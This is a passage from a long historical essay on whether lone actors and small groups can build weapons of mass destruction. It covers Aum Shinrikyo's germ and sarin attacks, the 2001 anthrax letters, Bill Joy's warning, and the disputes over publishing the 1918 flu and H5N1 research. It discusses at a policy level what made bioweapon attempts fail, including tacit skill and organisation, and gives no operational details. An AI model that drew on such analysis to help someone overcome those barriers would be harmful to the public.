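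No terrorist or lone actor has set off a nuclear explosion since then, and nobody outside a government is known to have built a nuclear bomb. The guards are probably not the only reason. Few people may have seriously tried, and those who did may have lacked the skill as well as the material. But the record fits Taylor's claim about where the obstacle lies at least as well as it fits the fear he helped to spread.

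The budget of the search team, now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, grew from $8.7 million in 1986 to about $260 million by 2023, though the team also took on other work, such as responding to reactor accidents. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA passed on a report that terrorists might have a stolen Soviet weapon and be taking it to New York. Searchers drove through the city in unmarked vans, covering more than 900 places and starting again whenever they reached the end of the list. They kept this up for almost four years and never got a seriously worrying reading.

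Such searches cannot be counted on to make up for a failure to guard the material. An international task force concluded in 1986 that finding a shielded bomb hidden in a city would be "a virtually impossible task" for the team. The team's officials call it the last line of defence. They also say that American nuclear weapons and materials are kept in some of the most elaborately guarded buildings in the world, but that no system is infallible.

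## Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters, 1990 to 2001

In the early 1990s the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb, but it never made one. The sect also worked on germs and poisons, which don't require a uranium plant, and in 1995 it used poison to kill people on the Tokyo subway. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and the FBI concluded that this was the work of one person. These two cases provide much of the evidence on how much harm people outside a government weapons programme can do with chemical and biological weapons.

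### Aum's germs and its nerve gas

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, started Aum as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The sect seems to have turned to large-scale violence after Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

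Much of what outsiders know about Aum's germ programme comes from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, for the study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). The Japanese police had shown less interest in the programme because it hadn't hurt anyone. Some of the details are uncertain because the members were recalling events from many years before.

The sect spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built facilities to make them. The man in charge of biology had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. About a dozen people close to Asahara carried out the attacks. Ordinary members worked in the production plants, often without knowing what the work was for.

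In 1990 the sect sprayed huge volumes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, one of the most powerful poisons known, around the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 Aum tried anthrax, a bacterial disease that can kill people who inhale its spores, spraying the bacteria from the roof of a building it owned in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The bacteria turned out to be a strain used in vaccines.

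Asahara's explanation for these failures was that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time on it.

The sect had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on Tokyo subway trains. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Early reports gave 12 deaths, and the usual figure is now 14. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts the number of severe injuries at 50 and estimates that a more effective release could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. The sect had worked for years and wanted to start the apocalypse, so the attack fell far short of its aim.

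Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, thinks practical skill explains the difference between the two programmes. When his team presented its findings, he said that people with the right training can follow a recipe to make chemical weapons, but that in biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him. Aum's chief biologist had trained in viruses and lacked that feel, though he would have looked well qualified on paper because degrees are a poor guide to tacit knowledge.

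The sect was also badly run. It pursued one futuristic weapon after another, and sent members to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled their weapons plants. Work started again in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim. The sect also avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections because it feared that somebody could trace the order.

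Bleek concludes that Aum's germ attacks would have failed for several independent reasons, so fixing any one mistake would not have made them succeed. This is reassuring about a lone actor, who would presumably have far less money and help. But he also thinks bungling had as much to do with the outcome as the difficulty of the task, and another group might make fewer mistakes. One very strange sect is not enough evidence to judge how hard the task would be for competent people.

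### A thriller in the Oval Office

American officials drew a more alarming lesson from the Tokyo attack. It became the leading example of a "new terrorism", according to the Los Angeles Times (2000), and the fear soon extended to germs, although Aum's germ attacks had failed. In 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A group of government experts later wrote that his estimate was 100 times too high.

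That October Richard Preston, known for *The Hot Zone*, a non-fiction best-seller about Ebola, published the novel *The Cobra Event*. In it a deranged scientist releases an engineered virus in New York, and a young government pathologist hunts for the source. The victims seem to have a cold, then begin to chew off their own lips and fingers. Salon (1997) reported that experts found the plot highly realistic. It described the attack as Iraqi-backed, but readers mostly remembered the lone madman.

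Virologists found the virus much less realistic. In *Science-Fiction Policy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), C. J. Peters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said there was "no way in hell it would work". Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist who had studied viruses for half a century, agreed and said that people in the biological defence business were making a living by scaring the public.

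In April 1998, President Clinton met scientists and cabinet members to discuss bioterrorism "as a result of having read" the novel, according to the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, whom Time quotes. The briefing impressed him enough that he asked the experts to repeat it for senior officials. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Plans Vaccine Stockpile Against Germ Terrorism* (1998) reported that he was about to order a store of vaccines for civilians as well as soldiers. In June, he asked Congress for another $294 million. The White House's *President Requests Additional Funding for Protection Against Biological and Chemical Terrorism* (1998) lists $190 million for equipment, training and planning, mostly for state and local governments. Another $94 million was for better disease surveillance and the first civilian stockpile of antidotes and antibiotics, and the rest was for research.

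On 21 October 1998, exactly a year after the novel came out, Clinton signed a law that provided about $51 million for the stockpile. His health secretary, Donna Shalala, opened an article on the new policy by discussing the book. The stockpile still exists, and officials drew on it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Preston's influence on this is harder to judge. When reporters asked Clinton where his interest came from, he mentioned the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, Tokyo, Oklahoma City and the Soviet Union's old weapons programmes before he mentioned the novel, according to the White House's *Interview of the President by the New York Times* (1999). He thought Preston's sources "seemed fairly credible". He also listed the bombings of American embassies in Africa, but those happened in August 1998, after he had asked for the money. Clinton was plainly worried before he read the novel,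 but it probably made the danger vivid to him and led him to meet the experts sooner.

MIT Technology Review objected that the government was taking its priorities from a thriller. It argued that the money would save more lives if spent on vaccines for common diseases, since tuberculosis had killed about 3 million people in 1997 and malaria perhaps 2.7 million, while Ebola killed about 25 in a typical year. The comparison of known harms is hard to fault, but it is a weaker argument against spending on biodefense as insurance, which people buy for events that haven't happened to them. Much of what Clinton wanted, such as quicker detection of outbreaks, would also help against natural disease.

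Clinton's forecast was more measured than Cohen's demonstration with the bag of sugar. He told the reporters that people shouldn't worry much about the very near future, but some group, probably terrorists, would very likely use or threaten to use chemical or biological weapons within the next few years. He said he would be the happiest man on earth if critics could call him "a kook" in 20 years because nothing had happened.

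Preston's villain was a scientist, but none of the items in the June request dealt with checking the scientists who worked with dangerous germs.

### The anthrax letters

The first known letters, postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, went to the television presenter Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Whoever wrote the letters dated them "09-11-01" and tried to sound like an Islamist terrorist.

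The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two Washington postal workers, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. None of the recovered letters was addressed to any of them. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and the main sorting centre in Washington stayed shut for more than two years.

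The FBI spent years following false leads or had no leads at all. By August 2002 the public knew that the FBI was investigating Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, but it later ruled him out. In 2007 the FBI's scientists traced the spores to a single flask at the same laboratory. Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, had created and maintained the batch in that flask.

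The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the rest of the case against him. Ivins had been alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. He used to drive long distances to post letters and parcels under false names. Since his student days he had been obsessed with a sorority that had an office next to the Princeton mailbox where the letters were posted. His vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and revived after them. In July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, he killed himself with an overdose. The Justice Department (2010) closed the case and announced that Ivins had "acted alone", though the case never went to trial.

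The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review its laboratory work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The spores in the letters shared genetic features with those in the flask, as one would expect if they came from it. But some of the same mutations might have arisen independently, and the FBI had not rigorously explored this possibility. The review committee called the link "not as conclusive" as the Justice Department had claimed. It also wanted a closer look at samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax, because tests on them had given inconsistent evidence of the strain used in the letters.

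The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) does not clear Ivins. It stresses that the committee was not asked to judge his guilt and had not reviewed the police work. Claire Fraser-Liggett, whose team did much of the genetic research, told PBS (2011) that the science was "very solid" but that she was not convinced the government had proved its case. The Government Accountability Office's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results and did not fully understand how the mutations it relied on arise. The FBI stood by its conclusion, according to CBS News.

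These doubts affect more than the laboratory evidence, because investigators used the flask to narrow more than a thousand possible suspects to a handful. They ruled out everyone with access to it except Ivins, but that points to him only if the spores came from the flask. The other evidence against him is extensive but circumstantial. He is a strong suspect, though reasonable people can doubt his guilt.

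### If the attacker was an insider

If the FBI is right that Ivins alone mailed the anthrax letters, the government had given him the bacteria, the equipment and two decades of practice, and he had to supply only the intent. He would be a lone actor, but much more like an unstable missile officer than a student with a library card. His case would provide almost no evidence about whether an amateur could do the same.

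The Justice Department argued that the mailer must have had considerable technical skill. But the Academies' committee found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the work had taken, according to Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger*. So the powder can't prove that only an expert could have made it. The strain is better evidence about the attacker. Researchers isolated it from a dead cow in Texas in 1981, laboratories then shared it, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. Even if Ivins was innocent, the bacteria very probably came from a laboratory, and the attacker most likely worked in one or knew somebody who did.

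The death toll is also a poor guide to what such a person could do. The letters to Brokaw and the *Post* told the reader to take penicillin, and a man who wanted to rescue his vaccine programme would have needed to frighten people more than to kill them. If that was the motive, the five deaths were caused by an expert who was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

Counting and locking up the stock works for warheads but does little against someone who can grow more of a pathogen. The two-person rule would have hindered someone working alone at night, though researchers, unlike missile crews, often have good reason to work odd hours.

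The remaining safeguard is screening. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, authorised by a federal judge, reviewed Ivins's records and found that his decades of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or handling dangerous germs, according to Lawfare. CBS News reported that the Army gave him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The panel had the advantage of knowing whom the FBI blamed. Most people with a psychiatric history are harmless, and the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed in a "bioterrorist profile". Screeners could have caught Ivins by reading his file, which recorded many of his problems, but they would be much less likely to catch a quiet colleague who had never told a therapist anything.

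NTI's *Risky Business* says that an insider attack seemed impossible at first, because people assumed a high-level clearance review would have uncovered the threat. Research on anthrax is still the best defence against it, and that research increases the number of people who know how to handle it.

### Why such attacks are rare

Although the danger of a biological attack kept a president awake at night, Bleek knows of only two attempts by people outside a government programme to make and spread anthrax or any other airborne biological weapon: Aum Shinrikyo's and the anthrax letters.

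One explanation is that hardly anybody wants to do it. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, so a very large number of people must be able to at least make a start. If Ivins was guilty, he is one exception among them in a quarter of a century. People who do want to kill many strangers seldom have such training and can usually get a gun instead.

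In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, shows that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that spending more money rarely produces the expected results. Her view is almost the reverse of Theodore Taylor's view of the nuclear bomb. With germs, the ingredients are easier to obtain, and the obstacle is skill and knowledge, much of which passes from one scientist to another as they work together. According to a George Mason University account of her views (2024), even a thorough understanding of a germ's civilian uses does not easily turn into the ability to make a weapon of it.

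Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is about organisations as much as individuals. In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she found that success depends on how a programme divides up its work, how its managers behave and whether its people can talk to each other. Small programmes such as South Africa's and Aum's had the same problems as large ones. Secrecy makes these problems worse, especially for terrorists, who have to hide everything, because people who hide their work can't freely share what they have learned.

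This is the best account of why Aum failed, and it fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi found among bomb designers. It applies less well to one person. Someone working alone has no colleagues to learn from, which is a serious handicap, but also has no erratic guru or rival departments. Someone like Ivins could have learned the skill over many years in a well-run laboratory and then used it alone. State programmes also wanted dependable weapons for war, while an attacker who would settle for five deaths and a national panic could use a less reliable one.

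### Whether the record will hold

The usual reply is that the record of rare attacks reflects the tools people had at the time. If better tools make attacks easier, the record may not help us much in predicting future ones.

How strong the reply is depends on which explanation is right. If attacks are rare because almost nobody wants to commit one, easier methods will add only a few, though with some weapons a few could be too many. But if a fair number of people would like to and can't, the record hides them, and a tool that supplied the missing skill could bring a sudden change. The number of known attacks is the same in both cases, so counting attacks won't tell them apart. (This is also why Transformer treats AI as a worry, since it might narrow the gap between the people with the motive and the people with the skill.)

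Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new technology, including AI, removes the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Her view has plenty of historical support, and people have often predicted too early that biology was about to become easy. But some laboratory methods do become routine, as copying DNA did, so her evidence can't show that the next tool will need as much expertise as the last one.

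The record is also less complete than it looks. Aum attacked Tokyo with germs several times, and nobody outside the sect found out for years. Other attempts may have failed so completely that nobody noticed them. If so, more people have wanted to carry out such attacks than the record suggests, and succeeding is harder.

Bleek sees a practical warning in the sect's persistence after each failure. By the end of 1993, the sect had been trying to kill people with germs, on and off, for almost four years, and as far as anyone can tell it had not made anyone ill. Someone who judged its weapons by that record would have wrongly expected the next one, sarin, to fail too.

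## Bill Joy's warning and the disputes over publishing virus research, 2000 to 2012

In April 2000, a year and a half before the anthrax letters, Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that new technologies would soon give individuals a power to destroy that only states had held. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) was a call for less technology from an unlikely person. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped found the computer company Sun Microsystems, where he became chief scientist.

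Joy's unease began in a hotel bar in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. In a book by Kurzweil, Joy read a passage about machines taking over and thought it had some merit. He then turned the page and found that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Kaczynski had killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy also remembered *The White Plague*, a novel in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and takes revenge with a new contagious disease. He said the world was lucky that Kaczynski had been a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

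Much of the essay is about a separate fear, that robots will replace people. Its argument about individuals starts from nuclear weapons, which a country could build only with practically unobtainable raw materials and information that governments guarded closely. Chemical and biological weapons also tended to take large programmes. Joy thought the newer technologies of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) would need neither big plants nor rare ingredients. Anyone with the knowledge could use them, so individuals and small groups would be able to misuse them or cause accidents.

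He added that the products of these technologies can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a virus can multiply as it spreads, so the damage no longer depends on how much the attacker can manufacture. This would help a lone actor more than an army, which can afford a factory. Governments had developed the old weapons in their own laboratories, where they could control access, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, through the same work that promised cures for diseases.

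Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to distinguish it from weapons of mass destruction, which require materials and industrial plants as well as knowledge. He expected it to bring a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

Joy's argument is weakest where he moves from "no rare materials" to "knowledge alone", because he either leaves out practical skill or assumes that it comes with the knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo's germ programme needed no rare materials and still failed, partly because its members lacked that skill. Joy was making a forecast, so one sect's failure doesn't refute him, but he gave little reason to think that the skill would become as easy to copy as the information.

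He also grouped technologies at very different stages. Genetic engineering was already changing crops in 2000, but self-copying nanomachines existed only as proposals. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build them was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one that could survive on its own.

### Giving up some research

Joy considered two ways to escape these dangers and rejected both. He argued that moving into space would leave most people behind, and that the dangers would probably follow those who left. He also thought building shields might be as risky as having none. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act like an immune system and destroy dangerous ones, but Joy objected that nothing could stop it from malfunctioning and attacking living things.

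The only option Joy saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention turned into a treaty. According to Joy, the government had realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that terrorists or hostile states could then easily copy them.

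Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder than it had been with nuclear technology, which gives off measurable radiation and whose civilian and military uses were reasonably easy to separate. He said inspectors would have to look into companies and computer networks, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would need something like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

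The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. The treaty also required governments to give up only weapons, which had no commercial use, whereas Joy was asking companies and universities to give up research that might make money and save lives.

Relinquishment, Joy's remedy, would work less well the more accurate his diagnosis was. If one person with the right knowledge could kill millions, relinquishment would have to bind practically everybody, and a single cheat would be enough to defeat it. It makes more sense if an attacker needs more than knowledge, because slowing research or keeping some of it unpublished would then add one more obstacle to several others.

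### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, of Xerox, and Paul Duguid agreed that Joy had raised real dangers. But in *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused him of tunnel vision for projecting the path of each technology into the future as though nobody would do anything about it.

They took their first example from the atomic age. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted cars powered by a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter, and a world without classes or nations, though he saw a problem if uranium reached "eccentrics and criminals". As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Engineering problems, protests, regulation and money held nuclear power back.

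Their more recent example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s it seemed unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Within a few years, European regulators, Indian protesters and nervous consumers had slowed it so much that one supporter declared it dead.

They pointed out that nothing can replicate without the right surroundings. A virus needs hosts, and human hosts can organise against it, as they did with sanitation, health codes and the tracking of infectious diseases. They also thought that modern scientists, unlike Dr Frankenstein, compete and cooperate so closely that they are always watching each other's work. They wanted new institutions to strengthen these defences, like those created in the nuclear age. If Joy's warning led people to build them, it would help to prevent the harm he predicted.

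They also worried about overreaction. Thomas Malthus had calculated in the eighteenth century that population would outgrow the food supply, and his reasoning provided a rationale for harsh treatment of the English poor.

Brown and Duguid's reply answers the claim that disaster is inevitable well, but it deals much less well with the lone actor. Farmers, shoppers or regulators can stop a company from selling modified maize, but someone who wants to spread a disease doesn't need customers. Scrutiny by colleagues may not stop an attacker either. The anthrax letters came in the same year as the reply, and if the FBI is right, the sender had many colleagues. Brown and Duguid mentioned Kaczynski in a footnote and conceded that people who cut themselves off from others can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". This was their main disagreement with Joy, and neither side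 had much evidence.

They were right to doubt that nanomachines were coming soon, but wrong to think that computers were a long way from being able to hold a conversation.

Their most useful point is that people can still limit the harm from a germ after its release. Doctors can detect an outbreak, isolate patients and develop a vaccine, whereas nothing comparable can protect a city from a nuclear explosion. But people who defend against a virus have to study it, and they usually publish what they learn.

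### The 1918 influenza virus

In October 2005 the journals *Nature* and *Science* published research that completed the genome sequence of the influenza virus that killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The researchers had also reconstructed the virus. This work was the first major test of whether anyone would follow Joy's advice to forgo dangerous knowledge.

The journals had reason to think they had permission, because the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had voted unanimously for publication. The American government had created the board, a committee of outside experts, a year before the papers appeared to advise it on dual-use research. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, note that the board decided quickly and with little public debate. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012) adds that government agencies and the health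 secretary raised doubts at the last minute and nearly stopped the papers.

Fauci and Gerberding (2005), the heads of the government's infectious disease institute and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, made the public case for openness in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*. They argued that the work would help scientists recognise dangerous changes in H5N1, a bird flu that had by then killed 60 of the 116 people known to have caught it since late 2003. They also said that the techniques were not new, that a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible to enforce, and that the certain benefits far outweighed "theoretical risks".

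Critics feared that resurrecting the 1918 flu virus might set off the kind of pandemic the research was supposed to prevent (von Bubnoff 2005, *The 1918 flu virus is resurrected*, *Nature*). *Science* published the research with an editorial by the Nobel laureate Phillip Sharp. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, Sharp thought people could take comfort from the number of organizations consulted, since this showed that the system was working.

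Kurzweil was not reassured, and on 9 October his website published his demand that the government remove the genome from GenBank, a public database (KurzweilAI, *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’*, 2005). Eight days later he and Joy, who had once been alarmed by his optimism, made the case together in *The New York Times*. They called the genome the design of a weapon of mass destruction and wrote that no responsible scientist would publish precise plans for an atomic bomb. They thought the genome was more dangerous than such plans because using it would not require plutonium or enriched uranium, and because a contagious virus could kill far more people than one bomb. They also wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

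The comparison is partly justified. Readers of *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb still needed an atomic bomb to make use of it, but there was no such barrier to recreating the 1918 virus. Fauci and Gerberding's remark that anyone with the will and the means could use the techniques also weakens their own argument, because if the techniques were widely available, the genome may have been one of the few things an attacker still lacked.

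But Kurzweil and Joy overstated how close the genome was to a finished weapon. According to *American Scientist*, specialists thought rebuilding the virus from its genome would be daunting and require considerable expertise. The magazine also argues that the 1918 strain would probably not cause another worldwide pandemic, since people now have some immunity from related strains, as well as vaccines and antibiotics. And unlike a bomb design, which does little to help people survive a bomb, the genome was useful to people making vaccines and drugs.

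Removing the data by then would probably have achieved little, since anyone could already have copied it. Nobody is known to have misused it, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, because there would also be no known misuse if nobody had wanted to try.

### The bird flu papers

The advisory board was far more worried in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted papers showing that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals. The virus had rarely passed from one person to another, which was the main reason it had not caused a pandemic.

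Fouchier announced his result at a conference before publishing it. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes a *New York Times* editorial that warned of "an engineered doomsday". The editors of *Science* and *Nature* asked the board for its opinion.

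In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full. The journals could print the main findings without the details needed to repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board mainly feared deliberate misuse, and that accidents in other laboratories were at first a secondary concern. The board's chair said it did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them.

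The board explained its reasoning in a statement on 31 January 2012. Its members wrote that biology had reached a crossroads, and that physicists had faced a similar situation in the 1940s with research on nuclear weapons. They also recalled the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had paused some of their work on splicing genes agreed on rules for doing it safely.

The physicists' work moved into secret government laboratories, while the biologists at Asilomar discussed safety in the open and then went back to work. The board wanted something in between, with the news public and the instructions restricted, and neither precedent showed how to do that.

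Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to a voluntary pause in such experiments, as *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* recounts. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to send the missing details only to the right people.

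On 30 March the board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its position. It was again unanimous about Kawaoka's paper, which it now wanted published in full, and it voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The majority had concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the work. Concerns from the American and Dutch governments delayed publication further. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May and Fouchier's in June.

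The reversal made the board look as if it had either panicked in December or given in by March, though it may have changed its position because it had learned more. According to *American Scientist*, the early alarm had exaggerated how deadly the altered viruses were. By March it was also clear that partial publication would be very hard to arrange. Still, six of the 18 people who voted on Fouchier's paper had seen the same evidence and were not persuaded.

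### Why secrecy fits biology badly

Secrecy in American nuclear research began before there were many results to protect. The government ran the work from early in the Second World War and chose who took part. Biology developed in universities and hospitals, where scientists make their careers by publishing. By the time a paper reaches a journal, colleagues have read the grant proposal, heard the talk and discussed the result informally. *American Scientist* argues that a great many people had already seen or heard about the bird flu experiments, so refusing to publish them would have slowed the spread of the information without containing it.

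Hardly anyone outside a weapons programme needs to know in detail how a bomb works, but many more people need information about dangerous influenza viruses. Doctors and veterinarians watch for them all over the world, many in the poorer countries where H5N1 was killing people. The information would be hard to keep secret if everyone with a legitimate need received it, and restricting it to a small group would leave out people who might be the first to see an outbreak.

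The third difficulty is that influenza viruses, unlike enriched uranium, occur in nature, where they live in birds and mutate constantly. *American Scientist* points out that changes like those made in the laboratory are always arising somewhere, and that most presumably die out because they harm the virus in other ways. A government can't control this process and can prepare for it only if it knows which changes are dangerous.

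Defenders of secrecy reasonably reply that published instructions help an attacker even if the same mutations can arise naturally. Nature produces mutations at random, while an attacker who reads a paper can go straight to the ones that work. Even a few years' delay is useful, because it gives others time to develop vaccines. A rumour that an experiment succeeded also helps an attacker much less than a full account of how to do it. The board thought that publishing the result without the method would preserve most of the benefit, because health authorities mainly needed to know that H5N1 could change in this way.

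That last answer is the best, though it assumes the method was useless for defence, which many influenza scientists denied. Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" argument from the *Progressive* case also reappeared. The board believed the possible harm was of "unusually high magnitude", and a pandemic, like a nuclear war, can't be undone. Unlike Warren, the board said that intent and capability had to be considered, but it had no good way to measure either.

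The fight over two finished papers suggests that publication is a poor moment at which to decide. Money has been spent, the virus exists, and several people know how to make it. A funding agency that asks the same questions before the work begins has more choices. On 29 March 2012, the day before the board's announcement, the White House issued a policy for reviewing dual-use research that the government pays for, as Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reported. (Later rules on ordering synthetic DNA tried to guard a material instead of a text, which is closer to how governments treat uranium.)

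The policy did not settle the matter. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the board, compared the two sides to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and quarrel about what it is. In *H5N1* (2014), she saw no consensus on who should oversee such research.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, observed that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety. Both had been on the board in 2011, when its main concern was malicious readers. The fear of a careless experimenter, which physicists had more or less dropped in 1945, had returned. It was better founded this time, because a virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread by itself. In 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it relaxed the ban.

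In the summer of 2026 it issued a new policy for stopping high-risk research in the life sciences, according to *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such experiments, welcomed the policy and asked what other countries would do. Joy's relinquishment has the same problem, because it also depends on whether other countries follow.

### A bet on a million casualties

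The astronomer Martin Rees shared Joy's fear. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* records that the psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 in a $400 bet, with the winnings going to charity.

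Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about organised terrorists, but also about "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. Rees (2021) returned to this person in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, a *New Statesman* article he wrote with Pinker. He calls the real nightmare a deranged loner with biological expertise who thinks there are too many humans and doesn't care who gets infected. Governments and terrorists with definite aims would hesitate to release something they couldn't control. The article also repeats Joy's contrast with nuclear weapons.

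Pinker answered that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of those have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. Complicated plots also tend to fail because of mishaps, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance. He thought an extreme event that had never happened was a poor bet, and that people give pessimists too much credit for seeming responsible.

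Rees replied that one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world. The two positions are compatible, because the chance can be very small and still too large to ignore. As Pinker expected, no known deliberate attack came anywhere near a million casualties by the deadline. This counts somewhat against Rees's claim that millions of people would be capable of such an attack, since one might expect at least a few of them to try. It is much weaker evidence against a risk of, for instance, one catastrophe in a century.

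Then Covid-19 killed well over a million people in 2020. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Rees had won if it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, but both men agreed that they couldn't rule out a leak, and they put off the decision.

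In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who thinks a leak likely, described the test in *The Spectator* in December 2024 and complained that the agencies were never going to say this. One was Chinese, another no longer existed, and most of the rest had expressed no view.

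His complaint is justified. The test measured whether officials would commit themselves in public, and their silence counted in Pinker's favour. But the bet needed a rule that both sides could apply, and its original wording had none for an outbreak of disputed origin. In *Betting men*, a letter to the magazine, Pinker (2024) called the bet "too-vague-to-settle" as first written. He explained that he and Rees had adopted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus because it had a criterion and a deadline.

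That question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), closed with the answer "No", so Pinker has won by the agreed test. He had already acknowledged that winning would not settle the scientific question. He told Ridley that he was uncertain but put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted toward a leak. However, in Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the 27 original members of the World Health Organization's expert group on the origins of new diseases say that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

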